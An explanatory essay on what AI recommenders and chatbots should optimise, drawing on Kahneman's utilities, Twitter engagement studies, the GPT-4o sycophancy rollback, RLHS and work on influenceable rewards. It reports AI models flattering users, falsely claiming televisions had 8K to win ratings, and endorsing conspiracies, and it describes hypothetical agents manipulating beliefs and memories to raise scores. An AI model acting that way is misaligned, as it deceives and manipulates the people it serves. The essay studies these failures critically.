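A *recommender system* is a program that chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person. Twitter needs one because its users write about 400 million posts a day and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Twitter earns money from advertising, so it wants to keep people entertained, but that aim is too general to determine which post to show next. Most recommender systems instead predict *engagement*, which is what people visibly do with a post. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten of these actions for each tweet, including whether the user would reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

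To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, using reward signals that score its answers. Part of the score usually comes from people's judgements. Developers often train a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its predictions as a reward signal.

Each signal roughly matches one of Kahneman's kinds of utility:

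| Signal | Closest match | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, replies, time spent | Decision utility | People also click out of habit and reply to posts they dislike |
| Rating given at once | Instant utility | The person is looking back on the answer and guessing how useful it will be |
| Judgement once the consequences are known | Remembered utility | The person may have learned new facts as well as remembering how things felt |

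Clicks show how people choose among the options on the screen, but they provide much less evidence about whether someone would rather spend an hour on Twitter or with a friend.

The match is weakest for instant ratings. Someone who gives a long conversation a thumbs-up is judging it in retrospect, so its peak and end may influence her rating. If the chatbot gave her advice, she hasn't acted on it yet, so her rating is largely a prediction of whether it will help. Hardly any company has a moment-by-moment record of how its users feel.

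### When more use means less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that she loves chips will refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will take it away. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

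Their model of a website works in the same way. The user has an impulsive part, "system 1", and a reflective part, "system 2". Each video has probability p of hooking the impulsive part, in which case she watches another without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective part decides. After each video, the reflective part still wants more with probability q. Each video is worth v to it on average until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Whenever she watches a video, she also gives up W, the value of what she would otherwise have done with the time.

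The average number of videos she watches is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

where the first term counts the videos she wants and the second counts the extra ones she watches on impulse. Her average benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9. She wants ten videos on average and gains 0.5 from each. The table shows what happens as the site makes its videos harder to stop watching:

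| Chance that a video hooks her (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, she would watch 19 videos per visit and get a benefit of −4, so her reflective part decides not to visit. If the site's operators measured only viewing, they would see steady improvement until she suddenly quit. The longest sessions they could get from her would leave her no better off than not visiting.

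Viewing can also rise because the videos get better. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.93, she watches 14 videos and her benefit is 7. Session length is 14 videos in both cases, so the site can't use it to tell whether her benefit was 7 or 1.

Appeals to impulse are not always bad for her, since videos that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Her benefit is then highest, at 6, when p is 0.5 and she watches 11 videos. But a site that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.9, and she would watch between 18 and 19 videos, again with no benefit.

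Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the site cares only about its users' well-being, so the problem in their model comes from treating what people do as what they want, not from advertising. They avoid this by making a different normative assumption, that the reflective part's preferences are the person's real ones. That seems right for the guest who wants the chips taken away. But Joe, who thinks a good life has room for some spontaneous cake, might object to a website that served only his reflective part.

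The model also assumes that the reflective part correctly predicts whether a visit will be worthwhile. Under this assumption, someone who keeps coming back benefits on average, so return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length. But people often predict their feelings badly, so a real user might keep returning to a site that makes her worse off.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

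In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared the tweets Twitter's engagement ranking selected with what users said they wanted. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

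The table shows the difference between the engagement ranking and the newest tweets, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how much answers typically vary, and differences of around 0.2 usually count as small.

| | Engagement ranking compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Wanted to see tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 |
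| Reader felt angry | +0.27 |
| Reader felt happy | +0.12 |
| Tweet was hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |

Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so the ranking is clearly better by that measure. When judged by what people say they want, it is barely better overall and worse for political tweets. Milli and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not cater to users' stated preferences, which is fair for political tweets but a little strong for tweets in general.

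Participants' feelings don't settle the matter either, because the ranking made them angrier but also happier, and the two effects are hard to combine in a single figure.

The researchers also built a third set for each person from the ten tweets she most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and made people happier. They were also less partisan, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Someone who gets the feed she asks for may therefore have a more pleasant time and hear less from people she disagrees with. That result is tentative, since there were only about 20 tweets to choose from and the engagement ranking had picked roughly half of them. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

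A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, suggests one reason why the posts people engage with on the site, now called X, differ from the posts they say they want. It found that the feed promoted posts that conflicted with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It seems that Democrats reply to such posts to argue with them, and that the system treats those replies as a sign that they want to see more. The audit did not test this explanation directly.

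### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too quick to flatter people and agree with them. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

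The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it thinks this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the company tried the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it decided to launch based on the users' reactions.

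The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a flattering model can do well on all three. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither statement shows how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

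Experiments provide better evidence that people reward flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more than people did. In two experiments, the 1,604 participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. This is a reason to be cautious about return visits as well as ratings. A person can decide after careful thought to go back to an adviser because she wrongly believes its advice is good.

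In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most discussed personal matters every other day with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging, while a control group used no chatbot. After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversation more helpful and felt better than those with the neutral one. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

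That difference is small, and they spent no less time with others. But a company that asked only about the chatbot would have missed the difference, no matter how long it waited to ask. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

Immediate reactions can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem or their hobbies. Straight afterwards, those who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the difference had gone. Talking about a problem can be unpleasant at the time, so a company that trained its chatbot only to put users in a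 good mood might teach it to steer conversations away from their problems.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution. A set is worth 1 to her if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A particular set has a 10 percent chance of having it, but a chatbot persuades her that the chance is 90 percent. When she rates the conversation, she expects to gain 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. On average, she will actually gain 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. The chatbot can raise the gain she expects just by changing what she believes, but to spare her the loss, it has to point her to a better set or tell her not to buy this one.

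Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose collecting ratings after people see the outcome of a choice. Waiting for real outcomes takes time and can harm people, so they used a language model to simulate what a customer would buy and whether it met her needs. The same model then played the customer and chose which of two chatbots had served her better. When they trained chatbots on simulated ratings given before the outcome, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell. In one case, a chatbot trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on ratings given after the outcome correctly said that none of the televisions had it.

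They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people in an online shopping exercise. Each participant had a product requirement, got information from one of the chatbots, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and could keep or return it. The objective score in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price.

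| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Objective score | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The later ratings agree with the objective score. But the researchers set the requirements themselves, so whether each purchase was a mistake was a matter of fact, as it is with electricity tariffs. Participants also learned the outcome within minutes. The experiment therefore shows how new information changes a judgement, but it doesn't test how people judge a purchase after owning it for months.

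Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes don't have to be accurate to remove the incentive to mislead people, as long as nothing the chatbot tells the customer can influence those outcomes. That seems right, although an inaccurate simulation could still teach a chatbot to give honest but bad advice.

### Ratings of real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use of Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They searched for conversations that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act against her values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. In some of these conversations, Claude agreed that a person was the target of a conspiracy. In others, it wrote someone's romantic messages word for word.

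A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind of severe potential was for false beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

The researchers also analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average.

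Ratings differed more when there were signs that harm had actually happened. People who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more positive ratings than average, and most showed no regret. Ratings were much lower when people had acted against their values or taken on judgements that were not their own. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and then told it things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". But the researchers identified these cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

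These ratings don't prove that people prefer being misled. Each one covers a whole conversation, only some users leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The researchers also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were disempowering about as often as the full set, so the model didn't favour such answers, as the raw ratings did, but it didn't reduce them either.

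### What later regret can establish

Regret is most informative when someone learns a fact she would have wanted to know before choosing. The customer whose television lacks 8K resolution can say exactly what was wrong with the advice, and anyone can check whether she is right.

A lack of regret is much weaker evidence than regret. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that Claude endorsed has no reason to regret the conversation. Most students in the cold-water experiment were willing to repeat the more painful trial. A system trained to avoid regret could succeed by giving good advice or by keeping people from discovering that its advice was bad.

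Memory adds errors of its own. If people judge a session largely by its best moment and its end, a video site could improve its next-day ratings by saving a very good video for last, without making the rest of the hour any better. Duration neglect also makes some findings hard to interpret. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes a study by Lukoff and colleagues of 86,402 sessions of app use, in which the length of a session predicted neither how meaningful nor how problematic people found it. Their ratings depended instead on whether they had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit. Perhaps long sessions are often worthwhile, as the model of Kleinberg and colleagues allows, or perhaps people ignore length when they judge a session, as the colonoscopy patients did. The video site could reduce this problem by showing people how long they had spent before asking whether they were glad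 they had.

The answer may also depend on when someone asks. *Before You Scroll Again* notes that people's regret about things they did tends to be stronger in the short run, while regret about things they failed to do builds up over the years. Suppose a chatbot encourages a man to tell a friend that he loves her, and she turns him down. He may wish a week later that he had kept quiet, but after ten years he may be glad he spoke, and perhaps would have regretted staying silent. A company that collected ratings after a week would teach its chatbot to be cautious.

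His regret may also be about bad luck. If there was a good chance that she felt the same way, the advice could have been sensible even though it went badly. One person's regret is weak evidence of whether the advice was bad, but if most people who follow a certain kind of advice regret it, luck is an unlikely explanation.

Even then, it helps to know how people would have felt without the advice. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem later said they had followed the chatbot's advice. When asked whether the advice had made them feel better, they answered about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't followed it. But people who had only discussed their hobbies, and followed some suggestion about those, reported the same benefit. Without this comparison group, the higher ratings would have looked like good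 evidence that personal advice works.

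## What a machine should optimise when a person's evaluations conflict

A company could measure clicks, instant ratings and later regret perfectly and still not know which of them its system should optimise. The computer scientist Stuart Russell offered a general answer in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates it as three principles. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It should start uncertain about those preferences. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

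In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell uses "preferences" to mean how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise".

The book treats Kahneman's two selves as one of the complications that people create for this plan. The three principles don't determine which self a machine should serve, because both affect behaviour. A machine that learned from the gasps of the man with two toasters would hand him the working one, but one that learned only from his choices would not. Since people often choose based on what they remember, as the students did with the cold water, a machine that learns mainly from choices will tend to favour remembered well-being.

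People may also have no preference to learn. According to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), researchers are teaching robots the preferences of people who may not be sure what they want. This makes sense for someone who has a preference but hasn't worked it out yet. But if Nora has no ranking of the mug and $5, there is no preference between them for the machine to learn, and watching her for longer won't reduce its uncertainty. Russell's plan can still work, because Nora prefers $8 to the mug in every frame and would rather have either gift than neither. But the machine needs another way to decide the remaining cases.

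### Five rules for booking a holiday

Suppose Nora asks an AI travel agent to book her a holiday, and it narrows the options to two. Trip A is a quiet week by a lake, and Trip B is a tiring walking tour with a superb last day. The agent predicts that A would score 60 out of 100 as lived and 40 as remembered, and that B would score 45 and 70. The as-lived score includes any pleasure she would later get from thinking about the trip, and the remembered score is how good she would judge it to have been.

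The agent could follow any of these five rules:

| Rule | Can anyone measure it? | Does it respect her? | How could the agent satisfy it by changing her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes now | Easily | It leaves the choice to her but ignores what she decided earlier | Make her the offer when she is tired or worried |
| Maximise total utility | Only with a record of every moment | It overrules her if she would accept discomfort for a purpose | Flatter her, sedate her or lower her expectations |
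| Maximise later approval | Easily, by asking afterwards | It uses her judgement, but only the latest one | Arrange the ending, alter her memories or hide what went wrong |
| Follow her considered instruction about which evaluation to use | Only if she has given one | It lets her decide what counts | Influence her before she gives the instruction |
| Stay uncertain and ask | Easily, but it takes her time | It lets her decide each case | Word the questions to get convenient answers |

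Total utility favours A and later approval favours B. If the agent follows the choice she makes now, the result may depend on which photographs she sees first. If she has said that she needs a rest and doesn't care whether she comes home with good stories, her instruction favours A. Without such an instruction, the agent could describe both trips and ask her which she prefers.

Total utility is the hardest to measure, partly because collecting a full record of how Nora feels would be disrespectful. The agent would have to monitor her throughout her holiday or keep interrupting it. In practice, it would have to predict her feelings from other people's records, and these predictions are least reliable for someone with unusual tastes.

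### Why the agent can't just take an average

An obvious compromise is to count both scores equally. That gives A an average of 50 and B an average of 57.5, so the agent would book B. But nothing requires the memory scale to run from 0 to 100. If it ran from 0 to 25 instead, the same memories would score 10 and 17.5, and the agent would book A:

| | Trip A | Trip B |
|---|---|---|
| As lived | 60 | 45 |
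| As remembered | 40 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 57.5 |
| Average with the memory scale shrunk to a quarter | 35 | 31.25 |

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that multiplying a reward function by a positive number is harmless. That would also be true here if the agent used only one of the two rows, but when it adds them together, scaling one row changes how much that row counts.

If one point of remembered quality is worth k points of lived quality, A scores higher when 60 + 40k > 45 + 70k, or when k is below one half. So the agent needs to know whether k is above or below one half, and neither column of predictions contains that information.

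The agent could try to avoid this by scoring the best available trip 1 on each scale and the worst 0. With only two trips, each then scores 1 on one scale and 0 on the other, so they tie. Adding a third trip breaks the tie, but whether A or B wins depends on the third trip's scores. If it scores 0 as lived and 35 as remembered, A's total is about 1.14 and B's is 1.75. If it instead scores 40 as lived and 0 as remembered, A's total is about 1.57 and B's is 1.25. Nora would never take either of these extra trips, because both are worse than A and B on both scales, yet the agent's choice between A and B depends on which one is available.

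Nora could supply an exchange rate herself by saying how much comfort she would give up for a better memory. But the agent would then be following the fourth rule and relying on her judgement about how to weigh the two scores. If it inferred the rate from her past bookings, it would be relying on her choices, including any mistakes.

### Improving the score by changing the person

An agent rewarded when Nora rates her holiday highly can find her a better holiday or get her to rate the same holiday more highly. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study machines that can do both. In their model, a person's reward function depends on her "cognitive state", which covers her beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things. The machine's actions can change that state, so the same action can be good by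 her earlier reward function and bad by her later one.

In one of their examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, and would not want to even if he came to believe them. But if he did come to believe them, he would want to see them all the time. The first recommendation scores −100 by his original standards and turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores 100 by his new standards. What the system should do depends on which Bob does the scoring:

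| Whose evaluation counts | Closest rule | Best policy for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | Total utility | Convert him, if there are at least three recommendations |
| Bob as he is at the end | Later approval | Convert him, even if there is only one |
| Bob as he is at the start | An instruction he can never revise | Leave him alone |

The last row looks reassuring only because Bob starts out sensible. If he were already a believer when the system learned his preferences, its best policy would be to keep him a believer and to convert him again if he ever changed his mind.

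Carroll and colleagues argue that many existing systems are closest to the first two rows. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement usually score each click as it happens, according to the user's preferences at that moment, even if those preferences have changed. Chatbot developers usually ask people to compare answers after reading them, so an answer can win by persuading its reader as well as by being good. On this view, one would expect this training method to produce chatbots that flatter users.

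They also prove that, in a simple version of the model where the change is permanent, a machine that maximises the sum of a person's momentary evaluations will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and can keep the changed person more satisfied on average. Suppose Nora rates her evenings at 6, and her assistant could gradually turn her into someone who rates them at 7, but the process would take a total of 30 points off her ratings. The higher ratings would make up for that loss after 30 evenings, so an assistant that planned only a week ahead would leave her as she is.

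Short planning periods don't solve the problem, though. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the damage to the reader's trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer periods.

The travel agent could improve Nora's memory of trip A by booking a wonderful dinner for the last evening, which she would probably welcome. It could also delete her photographs of the two rainy days, or keep mentioning a made-up afternoon of swimming until she remembered it. Each of these could raise the remembered score from 40 to 70, so they are equally good under a rule that counts only later approval. She could agree to some of them in advance, as a patient might agree to a longer procedure for the sake of a milder memory, but it is hard to imagine her agreeing to the false memory and still believing it.

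An agent that maximised good moments would have no reason to tamper with her photographs, unless looking at them made her sad. But it could tell her that all her plans were excellent, steer her away from a difficult conversation with her sister, or suggest another drink. It could tell her beforehand that the lake was dreary so that she would be pleasantly surprised. The agent could learn to do any of this without understanding manipulation, by trying different things and repeating whatever raises the score.

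Banning all influence would be too strict, since teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. Carroll and colleagues show that the mathematics can't separate good influence from bad. Suppose a sedentary man rates his first week of exercise at −100, then comes to love it and rates each later week at 100. The numbers are the same as Bob's, but most people would be much happier for a machine to encourage him. They are relying on a view about which changes are good for people that isn't in the model.

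One of the eight objectives Carroll and colleagues compare avoids choosing between a person's selves by allowing the machine to act only if every possible self would consider the result at least as good as that of doing nothing. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule, with possible selves in place of frames, and it has the same weakness. Bob's two selves disagree about every conspiracy video, so the system cannot show him any. That seems right for Bob, but the rule would also stop a machine from encouraging the man who hates exercise.

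### When influence overrides what someone wants

A person's policy includes what she does when someone manipulates or coerces her. In an appendix to their paper on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann try to define the worst kind of influence. They propose that a machine *overrides* her reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that she gets much less of what she wants than she could have.

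Suppose a manipulative advertisement gets Nora to buy a gadget she has no use for. A naive program would conclude that she likes gadgets. On the paper's definition, her reward function hasn't changed, and the advertisement has only made her worse at pursuing it. If she did want the gadget, an informative advertisement could lead to the same purchase without overriding her reward function.

Applying the definition requires already knowing what she wants, but her behaviour fits another account equally well, in which she is perfectly rational and wants gadgets after seeing advertisements for them. Choosing between these accounts requires a normative assumption, like the one needed to settle what her mug is worth to her.

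Even a small probability that the second kind of account is right can be dangerous. Suppose a machine scores 10 on either account if it leaves Nora alone. It could instead alter her so that she wants something very easy to supply. Altering her scores 200 if her altered wants are what count, which the machine thinks is 1 percent likely, and 9 if her original wants still count. The expected value of altering her is 0.01 × 200 + 0.99 × 9 = 10.91, so the machine expects to do better by altering her, even though it is 99 percent sure that this goes against what she wants.

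It also wouldn't help if the machine knew exactly what Nora wants. If she makes mistakes, the machine could get her more of what she wants by taking her decisions away from her.

The definition also counts too much as overriding. It has no neutral starting point, so a machine leaves Nora with high regret if it lets her make her own ordinary mistakes when it could have made her perfectly rational without asking. The definition treats this as no better than manipulating her into equally costly errors. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity and self-determination. Carroll and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing a machine's influence with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That baseline is more natural, but it can be hard to define "doing nothing" for an assistant someone uses all day.

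### Instructions and questions

The first three rules all reward the machine for a particular evaluation, which gives it a reason to change that evaluation. Following a considered instruction seems safer, because the person decides in advance what should count. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget this and order fast food.

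If the assistant refuses, it respects the decision Alice made when she thought about her health, but it also treats her as bound by a decision she no longer accepts. Holding someone to an earlier decision can go badly, as in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant motivates him to become one, he finds that he hates it. An assistant that kept following his original ambition would push him to keep writing for the rest of his life.

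So people need to be able to change their instructions, but a craving for chips shouldn't be enough to cancel one. Alice could settle this herself by including terms for changing her mind. She might tell the assistant that she can cancel at any time, but that the cancellation takes effect the next morning. If she still wants to cancel after breakfast, there is much less reason to think that she is doing it because of the craving. Derek could ask his assistant to check every few months whether he still wants to be a poet.

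An assistant could still influence Alice's instruction. If it earns reward for meeting whatever standard she sets, it will do best when she sets an easy one, so it has an incentive to soothe her worries about her health before she decides. Its developers can reduce this risk by making sure the reward doesn't depend on which instruction she gives, but they would have to notice the effect first.

Many people will never give instructions of this kind, and nobody can anticipate every conflict. The remaining rule is for the machine to stay uncertain and ask. Russell argues that a machine that is uncertain about its true objective will be more deferential and easier to control. Part of the reason is that asking can serve the person better than guessing. Suppose the travel agent thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Nora would choose B after considering everything, and that booking the wrong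 trip would leave her 10 points worse off. Booking B without asking has an expected loss of 4 points. If asking would bother her by less than 4 points, and her answer would be reliable, the agent should ask.

That calculation also shows when not to ask. Nora wouldn't want to approve every bus ticket. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, adds that people who have to confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of approving everything. Their approval would then mean very little for important actions.

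The calculation assumes that Nora's answer reveals a preference she already had. If she has no settled ranking of the two trips, the wording of the question may determine her answer, which is then poor evidence of what she prefers. Her answer can still be a decision, because saying "book the lake" gives the agent permission to book it whether or not she had a preference beforehand. Permission obtained by a slanted question is worth much less, so the agent should at least tell her that one trip will probably feel better while she is on it and the other will probably seem better afterwards.

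Following her considered instructions, and asking her when they don't cover a case, seems the best of the five rules for an assistant that can talk to the person it serves. It depends least on measurement, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in general whether moments matter more than memories. When the person is unconscious, or a decision has to be made in a tenth of a second, the machine has to rely on one of the other rules.

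### Standards for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a person's preferences are the wrong target for several reasons. A reward function ranks every pair of options, including pairs the person can't rank. People also build their preferences out of deeper values, such as loyalty or health, and the same values can lead to different preferences in different situations. Finally, developers usually ask people narrow questions, such as how well an answer follows instructions, and the replies don't show whether the answer was good for the person overall.

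Their argument from change is the most relevant here. If someone's preferences change because she has learned something, a machine can aim for what she would want if fully informed. But preferences also drift, or change because people adapt to bad circumstances or deliberately take up a new way of life, and then neither the old preferences nor the new ones are better informed. Serving only a person's present preferences gives the machine an incentive to shape them. Averaging over her past, present and future selves requires weights, as the two trips did, and treats her as a series of separate moments even though she is one person.

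They propose instead that developers align a machine with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general assistant, this means behaving as a good human assistant would. A good assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what someone wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision rather than pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it won't harm other people on her behalf.

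A defender of preferences could reply that this changes less than it seems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the assistant still has to learn what each person prefers. And in Russell's broad sense, Nora's wish that no one tamper with her memories is itself a preference, so a machine that served all her preferences would leave her memories alone. But this reply works only if the machine can't remove that wish along with the memories, whereas a standard that forbids manipulation applies whether or not she would still object afterwards.

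Another reply is that standards are just preferences about assistants, and that these could be as unstable as the prices people put on mugs. That is possible, but someone who can't decide between two holidays may be quite sure that she doesn't want her travel agent to deceive her. Psychologists could test how stable such judgements are, as they did with mug prices.

The more serious difficulty is that a standard may not settle the case. Two excellent travel agents could disagree about whether to recommend the lake or the walking tour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would presumably say that a good agent explains the difference and lets Nora choose, which returns us to the rule of asking. They also accept that ordinary reward learning is good enough for narrow tasks where people know how to weigh one thing against another, and give travel planning as an example. That seems right for weighing the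 price of a flight against its length, but Nora may never have considered how much comfort she would give up for a better memory.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish accounts of how they want their models to treat users, and neither asks the models to maximise any single evaluation. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, asks Claude to consider what a user immediately wants, the deeper goals behind her request, her unstated standards, her right to make her own decisions and her well-being. Claude should give "appropriate weight" to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. It should not flatter her, or encourage her to rely on it when that isn't in her interest. Anthropic accepts the kinds of reliance she would endorse on reflection. When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask her what she means.

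This is close to relying on considered judgement, but Anthropic gives no formula for weighing these things and says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It also wants people to leave conversations feeling better off. That aim is less reliable than the rest, because in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot too.

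OpenAI puts more emphasis on what the user has asked for. Under its October 2025 specification, the assistant should consider her long-term goals but never pursue goals that her instructions don't state or imply. If she is having trouble with a colleague, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. It may politely object to a request that seems to be against her interests, but it should respect her final decision. The assistant must not aim to increase OpenAI's revenue, and OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or to undermine people's autonomy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists the main changes in an August 2026 revision of the specification, but these concern other matters, such as how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises.

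The two approaches could treat Alice differently. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction from the same person replaces an earlier one that it contradicts, so the assistant would probably remind her of her plan and then order the fast food. Anthropic's text leaves more to Claude's judgement. Alice's original request is good evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, but what she has for dinner is plainly her own decision. Neither company's general rules settle what to do when someone has asked the assistant in advance to refuse her later requests.

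Both companies say that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. This may be partly because a written rule, such as one against flattery, can conflict with a reward signal based on users' ratings.
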